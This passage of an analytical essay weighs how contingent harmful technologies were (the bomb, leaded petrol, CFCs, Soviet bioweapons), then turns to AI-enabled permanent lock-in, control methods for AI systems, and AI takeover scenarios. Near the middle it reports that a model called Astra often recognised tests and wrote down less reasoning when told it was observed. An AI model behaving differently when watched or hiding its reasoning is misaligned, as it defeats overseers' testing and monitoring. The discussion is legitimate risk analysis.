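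Nobody knows how fast such effects usually fade. *Persistence* found no clear relationship between how long a period a study covered and the size of the effect it found, but seven studies are too few to show one.

Even if the average effect is real, it explains only about 6% of the differences between countries in women's participation in the labour force. In the Philippines, women from plough-using groups are no less likely to work than other women, and the country ranks among the most gender-equal in the world. In the north-eastern United States, the early factories hired many women because they had produced relatively little on farms. Norms can also change quickly. In the United States, where most people's ancestors used the plough, the share of women aged 35 to 44 in the labour force rose from 25% to 46% between 1950 and 1970.

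## Whether the harms would have come without the breakthrough

Alexander Graham Bell filed his telephone patent on 14 February 1876, a few hours before Elisha Gray reached the patent office, according to the blog (Roughly) Daily (2025). Without Bell, people would probably have had telephones at about the same time. If harmful technologies arrive in the same way, stopping one inventor would only delay the harm.

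### How often people invent the same thing

In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 inventions that several people had made independently at about the same time, according to AcaWiki's *Are Inventions Inevitable?*. The technology writer Kevin Kelly (2010) quotes two of their examples. Five men each claimed to have invented the steamboat, and at least six said they had independently applied electricity to railways.

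Robert Merton, another sociologist, called such discoveries "multiples". In 1961 he hypothesized that all scientific discoveries are multiples in principle (quoted in University of Turku's *Classics in Historiography of Science*). For example, many of Henry Cavendish's findings were still unknown when he died, and other scientists later rediscovered them. But Merton's *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (1963) points out that we usually know only who solved a problem, not how many others tried and failed. If fewer people had worked on the problem, it might have stayed unsolved for a long time.

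A list of simultaneous discoveries also can't show how common they are. In *How common is independent discovery?*, the economist Matt Clancy collects studies that measure this. In a 1966 survey of scientists, the chance that somebody else would publish a project's result first was about 2.5%. Of the proteins whose structures biologists worked out between 1999 and 2017, 2.9% were solved by more than one team. Simultaneous patents are far rarer, at about 0.02% of those granted in the United States.

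If the chance that somebody else makes a missed discovery is 2.5% a year, the chance that nobody has made it after 20 years is 0.975^20, or about 60%. If the yearly chance is 10%, that falls to about 12%. Clancy thinks the 10% figure is plausible for ideas that people can see will be important, because these attract many more researchers. Ideas whose importance becomes clear only afterwards are the most likely to stay undiscovered.

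The uses of harmful technologies were often easier to foresee than their harms. Carmakers wanted petrol that didn't knock, and refrigerator makers wanted a coolant that wouldn't endanger their customers. Rivals would therefore have kept looking if Thomas Midgley had found neither tetraethyl lead nor CFCs.

### From fission to the bomb

In December 1938 the chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, working in Berlin, found barium in uranium they had bombarded with neutrons. The physicists Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch soon worked out that the uranium nucleus had split, and within weeks laboratories in several countries had confirmed it. By spring 1939, teams in Paris and New York had shown that the splitting releases extra neutrons, which might split more nuclei in a chain reaction. Germany began a uranium project that April. By 1943 Britain, the United States, the Soviet Union and Japan were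 also doing research towards a bomb.

So five countries at war with one another had the same idea within five years, but only the United States built a bomb during the war. It spent about $2 billion and employed about 130,000 people at the peak, mostly to produce enriched uranium and plutonium. British scientists concluded in 1941 that a bomb was practical, but Britain lacked the resources to build one alone while fighting. German officials decided in 1942 that a bomb would come too late to affect the war, and kept their project small. American leaders made the effort largely because they feared that Germany would build one first. In peacetime, they might well have refused to spend so much on a device that might not work.

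The Soviet Union tested its first bomb, a close copy of the American one, on 29 August 1949, four years after the Americans. Spying probably saved Soviet scientists only about two years, since in 1951 they tested a lighter and more powerful design of their own. Hiroshima may have helped them more, because it proved that a bomb would work and persuaded Stalin to make the project a priority. The 1949 test therefore shows that the American monopoly was bound to be short. It is weaker evidence about when the Soviet Union would have built a bomb if nobody else had, though people often cite it as proof that the bomb was inevitable.

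Without the Manhattan Project, nuclear weapons would perhaps have arrived 5 to 20 years later. A delay of more than a few decades is hard to believe, since physicists in every large country understood the principle behind them.

Scientists could also have discovered fission earlier or later. Enrico Fermi's team in Rome bombarded uranium with neutrons in 1934 and almost certainly split some of the nuclei without noticing. The German chemist Ida Noddack suggested that year that the nuclei might be breaking into large pieces, but few scientists took the idea seriously. If more had, governments could have started bomb projects five years before the war. If fission had remained unknown until 1943, no country would have had a bomb by 1945.

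There seems to be only a small chance, perhaps one in twenty, that a ten-year delay in the bomb's arrival would have led to lasting international control. The United Nations would have been a decade old, and governments could have agreed on inspections before anyone had an arsenal to protect. But the Cold War would probably have been under way, and two rivals might have been racing to build the bomb first. Mistrust was a major reason the Baruch Plan failed in 1946, and ten more years of rivalry could easily have deepened that mistrust. Leaders would also not have seen what the bomb did to Hiroshima, so they might have been readier to use it, perhaps in a war in which both sides had dozens.

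The order of inventions might have mattered too. In *Differential Technology Development*, the futurist Anders Sandberg imagines a world that developed space rockets before nuclear weapons. People might then have settled other planets before a nuclear war could threaten them all. That would have required a much longer delay to nuclear weapons, since more than 80 years of rocketry have not produced a settlement that could survive without supplies from Earth.

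### The technological completion conjecture

Nick Bostrom has proposed a general version of the claim that inventions are inevitable. According to his "technological completion conjecture", people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide, unless scientific and technological development effectively stops.

Sandberg accepts that this can't be strictly true. The number of possible machines grows exponentially with the number of parts, so there are some fairly simple ones that nobody will ever build. He cares more about whether an advanced civilisation could obtain any significant capability that somebody in it wanted. This possibility worries him because some of those capabilities may be able to destroy the world.

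The conjecture includes no time limit. Charles Babbage was planning mechanical calculators in the 1820s, and engineers finished most of one of his machines in 1991. A harm delayed by 170 years would affect different people, who may be much better or worse prepared for it.

It also concerns capabilities rather than particular products. Setting off a nuclear chain reaction and preventing engine knock are both basic capabilities, but leaded petrol was only one way to prevent knock. Progress Forum's *Are Technologies Inevitable?* describes Clancy's similar view that a different history would have changed the timing, order and details of technology but not its main types. The choice of additive was one of those details, yet it caused nearly all the damage from leaded petrol.

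There were other alternatives to lead besides ethanol. Between the wars, British motorists could buy petrol blended with benzole, a liquid made from coal. From 1949, refineries could also raise octane by passing petrol over a platinum catalyst. Cars would have kept running without lead, although these methods cost more or had drawbacks of their own.

Somebody else would probably have found that tetraethyl lead stops knock. Chemists had known the compound since the 1850s, and engineers in several countries were studying knock. The 1926 decision to let companies resume selling it could more easily have gone the other way. A ban in the largest car market would have given makers of other fuels a strong advantage.

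### Technologies that people gave up

Nuclear weapons, leaded petrol and CFCs are well known because they did great harm or threatened to. Anyone who studies only such cases will overestimate how often dangerous technologies arrive and how long they last. A fair comparison must also include technologies that people considered and then abandoned, which are harder to find because they had little effect.

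In *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), the legal scholar Matthijs Maas describes many technologies that people delayed, abandoned or never built. The physicist Edward Teller planned a bomb about 670,000 times as powerful as the one that destroyed Hiroshima, but it was never built. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all abandoned "death dust", a weapon that would have scattered radioactive material. For centuries nobody in England built mechanised sawmills, because people wrongly believed that Parliament had banned them.

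Maas also counts 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that countries started or considered. Nine countries have nuclear weapons now, so only about a quarter of these programmes led to an arsenal that still exists. Someone who looked only at today's nuclear powers would think that countries nearly always finish the weapons programmes they start.

Maas has collected about 160 possible cases of restraint, but says that many need much more analysis. The true number could be higher, because governments may have left no record of ideas they dropped. It could also be lower, because some of these technologies may have worked badly, and giving those up took no restraint. Maas attributes the decline of early electric cars to buyers who thought petrol cars more masculine and better for touring, but the electric cars' batteries were also heavy and gave a short range.

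The research group AI Impacts uses a stricter test in its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*, which looks for cases where somebody gave up substantial value because of harms that would have fallen on others. *Incentivized technologies not pursued*, also by AI Impacts, lists only three cases that the group has investigated: solar geoengineering, nuclear power in some countries, and vaccine trials that deliberately infect volunteers. The group estimates that avoiding such trials led to between 100,000 and 1 million additional deaths in the COVID-19 pandemic. Restraint can therefore be a serious mistake, and three cases are far too few to show how common restraint is.

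Sandberg also reviews attempts to ban technologies. Governments agreed in 1995 to prohibit lasers designed to blind people, before any army had used them in battle. Attempts to ban file sharing and recreational drugs have been much less successful. Sandberg concludes that bans work best when a technology needs large, expensive and visible facilities, when few people want it, or when one authority can decide and enforce the rules. Nuclear weapons need large facilities, but several governments want them badly and no higher authority can impose a ban on those governments.

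Some harms occur if even one country goes ahead. If ten countries could each build a dangerous weapon, and each independently had a 90% chance of refusing, the chance that at least one would build it is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%. So even when individual countries have a long record of restraint, there can still be a high chance that one of them builds the weapon.

### The renunciation of biological weapons

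On 25 November 1969 President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons, which use bacteria, viruses or toxins to harm people, animals or crops. The American programme had just produced usable weapons after 25 years of work, according to Issues in Science and Technology's *Biological warfare*. The government destroyed its whole stockpile over the next three years but continued research on defences.

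The United States lost less by giving up biological weapons than it would have by giving up nuclear weapons. Nixon's speechwriter William Safire recalled Nixon saying that the country would answer a germ attack with nuclear weapons. Germs were also unpredictable on a battlefield, and poorer countries might copy a cheap weapon that the United States had shown to be effective.

The Biological Weapons Convention, signed in 1972 and in force since 1975, bans countries from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons. It has no system of inspections.

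The Soviet Union joined the convention but secretly developed the weapons it banned. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) dates the Soviet decision to build a huge new programme to between 1969 and 1971, about when Nixon was ending the American one. The programme aimed to use genetic engineering to make germs deadlier or hardier than natural ones. Nearly 50 institutes and factories worked on the weapons under civilian cover, in addition to five military sites, according to *Bioweapons from Russia* in Issues in Science and Technology. Foreign governments did not learn the programme's full scale until senior scientists defected in 1989 and 1992.

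Fear of the United States was one motive. In the late 1960s the US government ran a deception campaign that falsely implied it had a secret biological weapons programme. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, this may have strengthened an existing Soviet belief that the American work had never stopped.

Ambition also played a part. The Soviet government had suppressed genetics under Stalin and Khrushchev, and by 1970 its biologists were far behind those in the West. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist who advised the Soviet leadership, wanted money to catch up. Former weapons scientists called him the most influential advocate of the new biological weapons programme, which became the largest in history, and some thought he cared little about weapons. He is said to have remarked that nobody would pay for ten new drugs, "but offer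 one weapon and you'll get full support". The quotation may be apocryphal, but if the account is right, his need for research funding helped to create the programme.

In 1992 President Boris Yeltsin admitted that the programme had existed and had broken the convention, and ordered it to stop. Russian officials have since denied that it was ever offensive, and outsiders can't rule out that parts of it continue.

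The convention therefore failed for two decades to stop a large country from making the weapons. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a Soviet military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Still, no country is known to have used biological weapons on a large scale in war since 1945. Trager thinks the convention probably reduced their impact even though the Soviet Union broke it. Scientists can't openly work on them, and only Syria has recently claimed to have any. Trager concedes that nobody can be sure what would have happened without it. The weapons might have remained marginal anyway, because the countries best able to make them already had nuclear weapons.

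### Why unplanned effects tend to be harmful

Midgley did not set out to damage the ozone layer. In *What We Owe the Future*, the philosopher William MacAskill finds some reason for optimism in that people sometimes do good for its own sake but rarely do harm for its own sake. In *On the prospects of longtermism*, Persson and Savulescu (2024) accept this but argue that good intentions protect us less than he thinks, because it is easier to harm than to benefit.

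They argue that living things and ecosystems depend on many parts functioning together, so damage to one part can be enough to stop the whole. They point out that a driver could kill a crowd of people on any day but could hardly ever save that many. Accidents and side effects are therefore more likely to do harm than good. The harm also tends to last longer, because people have to keep working to maintain something good, while a death or an extinction lasts without any effort.

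Suppose a new chemical reaches 50 processes in the human body and has a 2% chance of disrupting each one. The chance that it disrupts at least one is 1 − 0.98^50, or about 64%. The chance that it improves any of them is much smaller, because they already work fairly well.

Persson and Savulescu also claim that no technology can do as much good as weapons of mass destruction can do harm. This is doubtful, since vaccination ended smallpox, which had killed roughly 300 million people in the twentieth century. But eradicating smallpox took decades of work in many countries, and a nuclear war could kill as many people in days, which fits their main point that it is easier to do harm than good.

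People now live more than twice as long as they did in 1800, which may seem strange if doing harm is so much easier than doing good. One explanation is that people choose which technologies to keep. They test drugs, withdraw dangerous products and copy what works. This selection fails when a harm is slow, hard to see or suffered by other people, as it was with lead and CFCs.

When we estimate how much harm a breakthrough added, we should subtract the harm that the likely alternative would have done. Without CFCs, more people would have died from leaks of the older coolants, and refiners who couldn't add lead to gasoline might have used more benzene, which causes cancer.

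### Rough estimates for four technologies

The table below applies the framework of significance, persistence and contingency to four breakthroughs. The nuclear row assumes a yearly chance of war of 0.05% to 1%, the range given earlier, and a war that kills 10 million people. The lead row uses UNEP's estimate of the deaths the bans prevent. For CFCs, Harry Slaper and colleagues estimated in *Nature* in 1996 that skin cancer in the United States and north-western Europe would peak at almost 10% above normal even with the strengthened treaty. The cotton gin made slavery more profitable but did not create it, and its row uses the common estimate that owners moved about a million enslaved people south and west between 1790 and 1860.

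| Breakthrough | Significance: harm per year | Persistence | Delay without it | Contingency | Judgement that matters most |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First atomic bomb | 5,000–100,000 expected deaths, or more | 100–300 years | 5–20 years | 2–20% | Whether a delay could have led to international control |
| Lead in petrol | Up to 1.2 million early deaths | About 100 years | 5 years to for ever | 5–100% | Whether another fuel would have won the market first |
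| CFCs | Up to 10% more skin cancer in some regions | About 136 years | 5–15 years | 4–11% | Whether the ban would have come at the same time |
| Whitney's gin | About 15,000 people forced to move | 72 years | 10–25 years | 14–35% | How soon another cheap gin would have appeared |

These figures are based on the assumption that a later start would not have changed when the harm ended. If the bomb and disarmament had both come ten years later, the world would have lived with the danger for just as long, and contingency would be zero.

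For nuclear weapons, even a small chance of a different outcome can change the contingency estimate a lot. Suppose the arsenals last 200 years and the first bomb would otherwise have come ten years later. Contingency is then 10/200, or 5%. If the delay also had a one in twenty chance of preventing the arsenals altogether, the early breakthrough added an expected 0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × 200 = 19.5 years of arsenals, and contingency roughly doubles to 10%. The early breakthrough could also have prevented some harm, for example if, after a delay, leaders who had never seen Hiroshima would have used many bombs at once.

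The range for lead is so wide because someone else was likely to make the same discovery, but leaded fuel was not likely to succeed again. If there was a one in four chance that other fuels would have kept lead out for good, and lead would otherwise have arrived ten years later, contingency would be about a third. Contingency would be higher if we treated the 1926 decision as the breakthrough, because a rival chemist could have repeated the discovery but could not have overruled a ban.

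For CFCs, counting years probably understates how much harm a delay would have prevented. World production of the two main CFCs roughly tripled between 1964 and 1974, then levelled off as scientists warned of the danger. If production had started ten years later but the warning had still come in 1974, companies would have been making about a third as much when growth stopped, and total emissions might have been less than half as large. Measured by damage rather than years, contingency could then exceed 50%. But the ozone hole would have been smaller and might have appeared later, so governments might have taken longer to agree on a ban.

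## Advanced AI: whether a harm could be made permanent

Harms that depend on people's choices can last for centuries, but so far governments and customs have always changed eventually. Some researchers think artificial general intelligence (AGI) could let whoever holds power prevent such change for millions of years. They define AGI as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. With AGI, a government might keep a cruel law in force long after everyone who chose it had died, or it might keep those people alive.

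### Why most effects fade

Many people who care about the distant future expect the effects of present actions to fade, or "wash out", unless those actions prevent human extinction. Extinction is permanent, but today's regimes will have been replaced many times over in a million years.

In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence*, MacAskill replies that extinction is less of an exception than it seems. If humans died out but most other mammals survived, he thinks another species would probably build a civilisation eventually. If none did, he gives roughly even odds that aliens would settle this part of the universe. If both chances were 50%, there would be a 75% chance that another civilisation replaced us. If the replacements were as good as we are on average, preventing extinction would be worth only a quarter as much as it first appears.

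If AI took control from humans, it would probably go on building its own civilisation. Anyone who calls that a lasting disaster is comparing one long future with another, so they can't dismiss all such comparisons as hopeless. This is a good argument for consistency, but it doesn't show that anything besides extinction lasts.

History mostly supports the objection. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted 12 years before other countries destroyed it, and the Aztec empire lasted about a century. *AGI and Lock-in* groups the causes of such collapses into foreign intervention, ageing and death, new technology, and rebellion. Foreigners can bring down a regime without invading. The economist Bryan Caplan argues that Soviet party members lost faith in communism partly because they could see that people elsewhere were richer and happier. New technology can also change values, as the printing press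 did by helping Protestantism spread.

The importance of dictators' deaths is disputed. Caplan thinks succession was by far the largest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China. But an analysis by Anders Sandberg suggests that the average dictator would hold power for only four more years if nobody aged. Both could be right, because most dictators lose power before they grow old, while those secure enough to die in office might otherwise have ruled for centuries.

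Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that AGI could remove all these causes of change. They claim only that this is feasible, not that anyone will do it. Their argument has three steps.

### Preserving the goals

A regime that wants to last must first keep an exact record of its goals. Writing does this poorly. For example, nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible what they think of a technology they never imagined. A stored mind could answer such questions. It might be a detailed computer copy of a human brain, or an AI that had spent years discussing difficult cases with the regime's founders.

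Computers can copy data almost perfectly by keeping several copies and using the value that most of them share. Suppose each copy of a digit has a 1% chance of damage in a year, independently of the others, and a computer repairs the copies every year. The chance that most copies are wrong in a given year is about 1 in 3,400 with three copies, 1 in 100,000 with five, and 1 in 2 billion with eleven. The error rate falls so quickly that a little extra hardware can protect a very large amount of calculation.

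The copies must fail independently. A meteor that hits a building destroys every copy inside it, so the regime would store them in many places. This step seems sound, since engineers already use the same methods.

### Making AI carry them out

Human officials have ambitions of their own, so a regime that relies on them is never fully secure. The second step replaces them with AI systems that are "aligned", meaning they reliably try to do what the regime wants. Nobody yet knows how to guarantee this. Finnveden and colleagues think a regime that already dominated the world would face an easier version of the problem than today's companies do, because it would need AI only as capable as humans, could ban rival systems, and could spend as much time and money as it liked on checking its own.

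Even an aligned system might change its goals as it learned. To prevent this, the regime could:

1. Reset most systems often to a version it had already tested.
2. Have less experienced copies supervise those that had learned a lot.
3. Restart the original version to judge any important new question, giving different copies the evidence in different orders.
4. Take a majority vote among the copies.

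Voting among copies corrects random errors, but it would not help if the same argument changed every copy's mind in the same way. A cautious regime could keep its systems away from that argument, or stop philosophy and technological progress altogether. Values that could not survive careful thought might then last because nobody was allowed to examine them.

Finnveden and colleagues are less sure of this step than of the other two, because they can't rule out every source of drift. Another reason for doubt is that a regime could not rely on tests that its systems recognised. Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*, reports that OpenAI's model Astra could tell about half the time that researchers were testing it, and that it wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading. The methods are far from working now, though a regime with decades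 to work on them might do better.

### Preventing disruption

The last step assumes a regime with no military or economic equal, but such a regime would still face natural disasters. By one estimate, the chance that a natural disaster permanently ends human civilisation this century is about 1 in 10,000. At that rate, the chance of at least one such disaster in a million years is 63%, so the regime would have to be much hardier than we are to last that long. It might be hardier, since machines don't catch diseases and could use nuclear power if dust blocked the sun.

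A dictator with advanced AI could prevent rebellion more easily than today's dictators can. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) points out that even a dictator needs supporters to run the state and put down uprisings, and those supporters can change sides, while an army of loyal robots would not. AI could also watch everyone. In 2022, renting computing power that may match a human brain cost about $10 an hour, so a round-the-clock AI guard for one person would have cost about $88,000 a year. A hundredfold fall in price would bring this below $1,000, which would take between 8 and 26 years if computing kept getting cheaper at past rates.

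Finnveden and colleagues are most confident that a regime could last for millions of years on Earth, because it could do so without changing at all. They also think it more likely than not that a society could last for trillions of years, unless it met aliens.

### MacAskill's further mechanisms

MacAskill thinks several other developments could have a similar effect, some of them without a world government.

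Advanced AI could make a harm permanent by giving those in power the ability to design the next generation. Most future beings may be AIs, and whoever makes them could choose what those AIs want. A dictator could create subjects who sincerely supported the regime, and would have no need to spy on them. Even a democracy might create only beings who shared its current morals. If moral progress depends on new generations disagreeing with their parents, it could then stop.

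Longer lives would also help people keep power. If Stalin could have made digital copies of himself, he could have filled the Politburo, the police and the army with them. People might also alter their own minds so that no evidence could ever weaken their religious faith or their loyalty to a party.

Fast growth could concentrate power in one country. MacAskill and Moorhouse give an example in which the size of an economy at time t is e^(t²), so its growth rate keeps rising. If one country is a single unit of time ahead, its economy is larger by a factor of:

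e^((t+1)²) / e^(t²) = e^(2t+1)

The leader is about 20 times larger at t = 1 and 148 times larger at t = 2. With ordinary exponential growth, e^t, the same head start would keep the leader about 2.7 times larger forever. The example shows that a small lead could become decisive, but only if growth accelerates this way and nobody copies the leader.

If defence became much easier than attack, even many separate powers could last indefinitely, and whoever claimed resources first would keep them. MacAskill thinks this might happen when people or machines settle other star systems. First claims could then fix the distribution of power among whichever groups were strongest at the time.

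### From ten years to for ever

A group would not need all this technology at the start. MacAskill describes a government that can secure its power for only 10 years but uses that time to secure the next 20, and then the next 40. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity".

Suppose the government has a 20% chance of losing power in each stage, and each stage is twice as long as the last. It then has about an 11% chance of surviving ten stages, which would take more than 10,000 years. If the government also halves the risk from one stage to the next, its chance of never losing power is about 65%. So the outcome depends on whether rulers get better at holding power faster than new threats appear.

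Some rulers would almost certainly try to make their beliefs permanent. In the thirteenth century Pope Innocent III began a crusade against the Cathars, a Christian sect in southern France, that killed about 200,000 people. By 1350 the sect had disappeared from Europe. MacAskill also mentions Mary I of England, who burned Protestants and made everyone attend Catholic Mass. Within a few years Mary had died and her Protestant half-sister, Elizabeth I, had outlawed the Mass. Mary and Elizabeth both wanted to settle the country's religion permanently, and Mary failed largely because she died.

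MacAskill estimates that the expected variance in the future's value will fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than extinction or AI taking control. Variance measures how widely the possible outcomes are spread. Suppose the future will be worth either 0 or 100, with equal chances. The variance is then 2,500, and an event that moved the chance of the good outcome from 50% to either 79% or 21% would reduce it by about a third. Most of the uncertainty would remain, but this would be a large change for one century. The estimate is MacAskill's personal judgement and is not calculated from a model.

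### Doubts about the argument

Nearly every step requires AI that stays aligned, because otherwise the regime can't rely on the AI systems that serve it. Finnveden and colleagues reply that if alignment failed, ordinary politics would probably not return, because AI systems with other goals would be in charge. Their control might also last, although they would face the same problem of keeping their successors loyal.

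A regime could also be stable for a long time without being stable for millions of years. To have a 90% chance of lasting a million years, it would need a yearly chance of collapse of only about one in ten million. Nobody could confirm a rate that low in advance. A century without collapse would be almost as likely if the yearly chance were one in 10,000, in which case the regime would last 10,000 years on average. Even 10,000 years is longer than recorded history, so doubting that a regime could last a million years is little reason to worry less about lasting harm.

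Rivals are a more serious obstacle. The writer Holden Karnofsky, who has argued that this may be the most important century in history, named lock-in as one of the weakest points in his case. He thinks technology could greatly reduce most causes of change, including death and natural disasters, but sees no particular reason why it would end military competition. Governments might still attack one another, or have to keep adapting to prevent attacks.

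Karnofsky does not conclude that the future would stay open. Competition might favour the hardest-working and most aggressive beings until they filled the galaxy, which would also be a predictable result. Rivals might also agree on a treaty and build AI systems to enforce it, as MacAskill suggests. Each side would need to inspect the other's military AI closely enough to be sure it would obey the treaty. The United States and the Soviet Union could not agree on inspecting mines and factories in 1946, and checking an AI's goals would be harder with present methods.

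People might also resist long before anyone had such power. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises scenarios in which humans gradually lose control to AI without meaningful opposition. He predicts conflict and organised resistance, perhaps provoked by the mere expectation of very powerful AI. This is a good reason to doubt any smooth path to permanent control, but a weaker one once a regime has its robot army. A frightened government might also use the unrest to justify building such an army.

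Some permanent arrangements could be good. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that people might want to guarantee basic rights or permanently ban weapons that could destroy civilisation. They think the best arrangement might be one that resists all change except through a few processes that people endorse, such as voting or moral reflection. This would leave later generations free to correct mistakes. However, the same methods could enforce a tyrant's constitution, and MacAskill notes that every group has a reason to act first if it fears that its enemies will. People may also be mistaken about which values are worth protecting, as slave-owners in 1850 would have been.

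### Whether the danger would ever end

People often describe advanced AI as a transition risk. On this view, humanity must solve the alignment problem once, and the danger passes if it succeeds. The philosophers Friederich and Dung call this the "Manhattan project framing". In *Against the Manhattan project framing of AI alignment* (2026), they question five assumptions behind it: that alignment is either solved or unsolved, that it is a single natural category, that it is mainly a technical problem, that people can realistically achieve it, and that it is clear how to measure it. They warn that the framing may encourage companies and governments to develop AI irresponsibly fast.

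If they are right, part of the danger is a state risk, which builds up for as long as powerful AI exists. Engineers might align one model well and fail with the next. Someone might retrain a safe model to do harm, or the model might face a situation nobody had tested. *Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* suggests that the history of the bomb could repeat itself with AI, because the risk might seem low in any one year.

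Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want to stop the development of superhuman AI, compare AI companies to people climbing a ladder in the dark. Each rung pays five times as much as the one below, but the top rung kills everyone, and nobody knows which rung that is. If each new rung had a 5% chance of being the top one, a climber who cared only about the average payoff would always take another step. After 20 steps, there would be a 36% chance that everyone was still alive.

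*AI Survival Stories* is a paper by philosophers on how humanity might survive AI. In a reply to critics, they doubt that people could deter AIs far more powerful than themselves. A nuclear-armed state, by contrast, can at least threaten to strike back. The philosophers also consider how alignment could fail over thousands of years, not just when the first such systems appear.

A future can't have both permanent lock-in and permanent state risk. To last a million years, a regime would have to reduce the yearly chance of losing control of its AI almost to zero, which would end the state risk. If AI keeps a yearly chance of catastrophe of even 0.1%, no regime that depends on it is likely to last more than a few thousand years. The state-risk view seems closer to how engineers have dealt with other complex technologies, which need continual work to stay safe. This is a reason to doubt the most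 extreme claims about lock-in, but it isn't reassuring, because a regime that depends on risky AI would probably end in disaster.

### The Collingridge dilemma in late 2026

AI is already hard to remove from daily life. OpenAI said in September 2026 that it had 1.2 billion weekly users. In November Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, raised $81 billion in the largest initial share sale on record, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Many investors now have a stake in further growth.

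But as Rodriguez points out, companies could stop developing stronger models tomorrow and people could go on using the ones they have. The permanent regimes described above would need systems that do not yet exist. AI is therefore still much easier to control than it would be if governments had already put it in charge of their armies.

In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which warned that AI might soon advance faster than people could understand or control it. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to slow AI progress. Ignorance of the risk isn't the main obstacle here either, but competition makes slowing down hard. Rodriguez reports that OpenAI paused its largest training run for a few weeks after finding that its Astra model was extremely good at hacking. It later released Astra even though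 outside testers could not tell whether the model was safe. OpenAI's safety rules also allow it to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without similar protections.

AI may also shorten the time available to correct mistakes. MacAskill and Moorhouse think it could produce a century of technological progress in a decade, while people and institutions keep their present pace. They imagine the last century running ten times faster, so that the Manhattan Project takes three months and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to answer the Soviet ultimatum in the Cuban missile crisis. Governments took thirteen years to agree on a treaty after the first scientific warning about CFCs. If technology advanced ten times faster, 130 years' worth of it would arrive during a response that slow.

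The first American laws mostly require companies to disclose what they are doing. California has required large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents since January 2026. A similar New York law takes effect in January 2027, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Anthropic raised about 80,000 times that much in its share sale. Illinois will also require independent audits from 2028.

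In September, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for slower AI progress in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). On 30 November he announced that the company had delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. WPXI reports that he considers six weeks substantial because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he argues that AI carries no fixed probability of disaster, because the risk depends on how people build and govern it. He wants laws that would require testing by government or licensed outsiders, and would block the training or release of models above certain capability levels unless safety had improved to match.

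Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a research group, estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. One company's pause does little if its own smaller experiments and its rivals' work continue. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, welcomes Amodei's essay but thinks it would take many years of slower development to make the risk very small. Amodei puts the American lead over China at no more than 6 to 12 months in most cases, so a slowdown of many years would probably need an international agreement.

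Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate such an agreement with China. Amodei thinks a pause is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. If he is right about those states, a pause by democracies alone could increase the chance of a permanent dictatorship. But every government can make the same argument about its rivals, as the nuclear powers have done since 1946.
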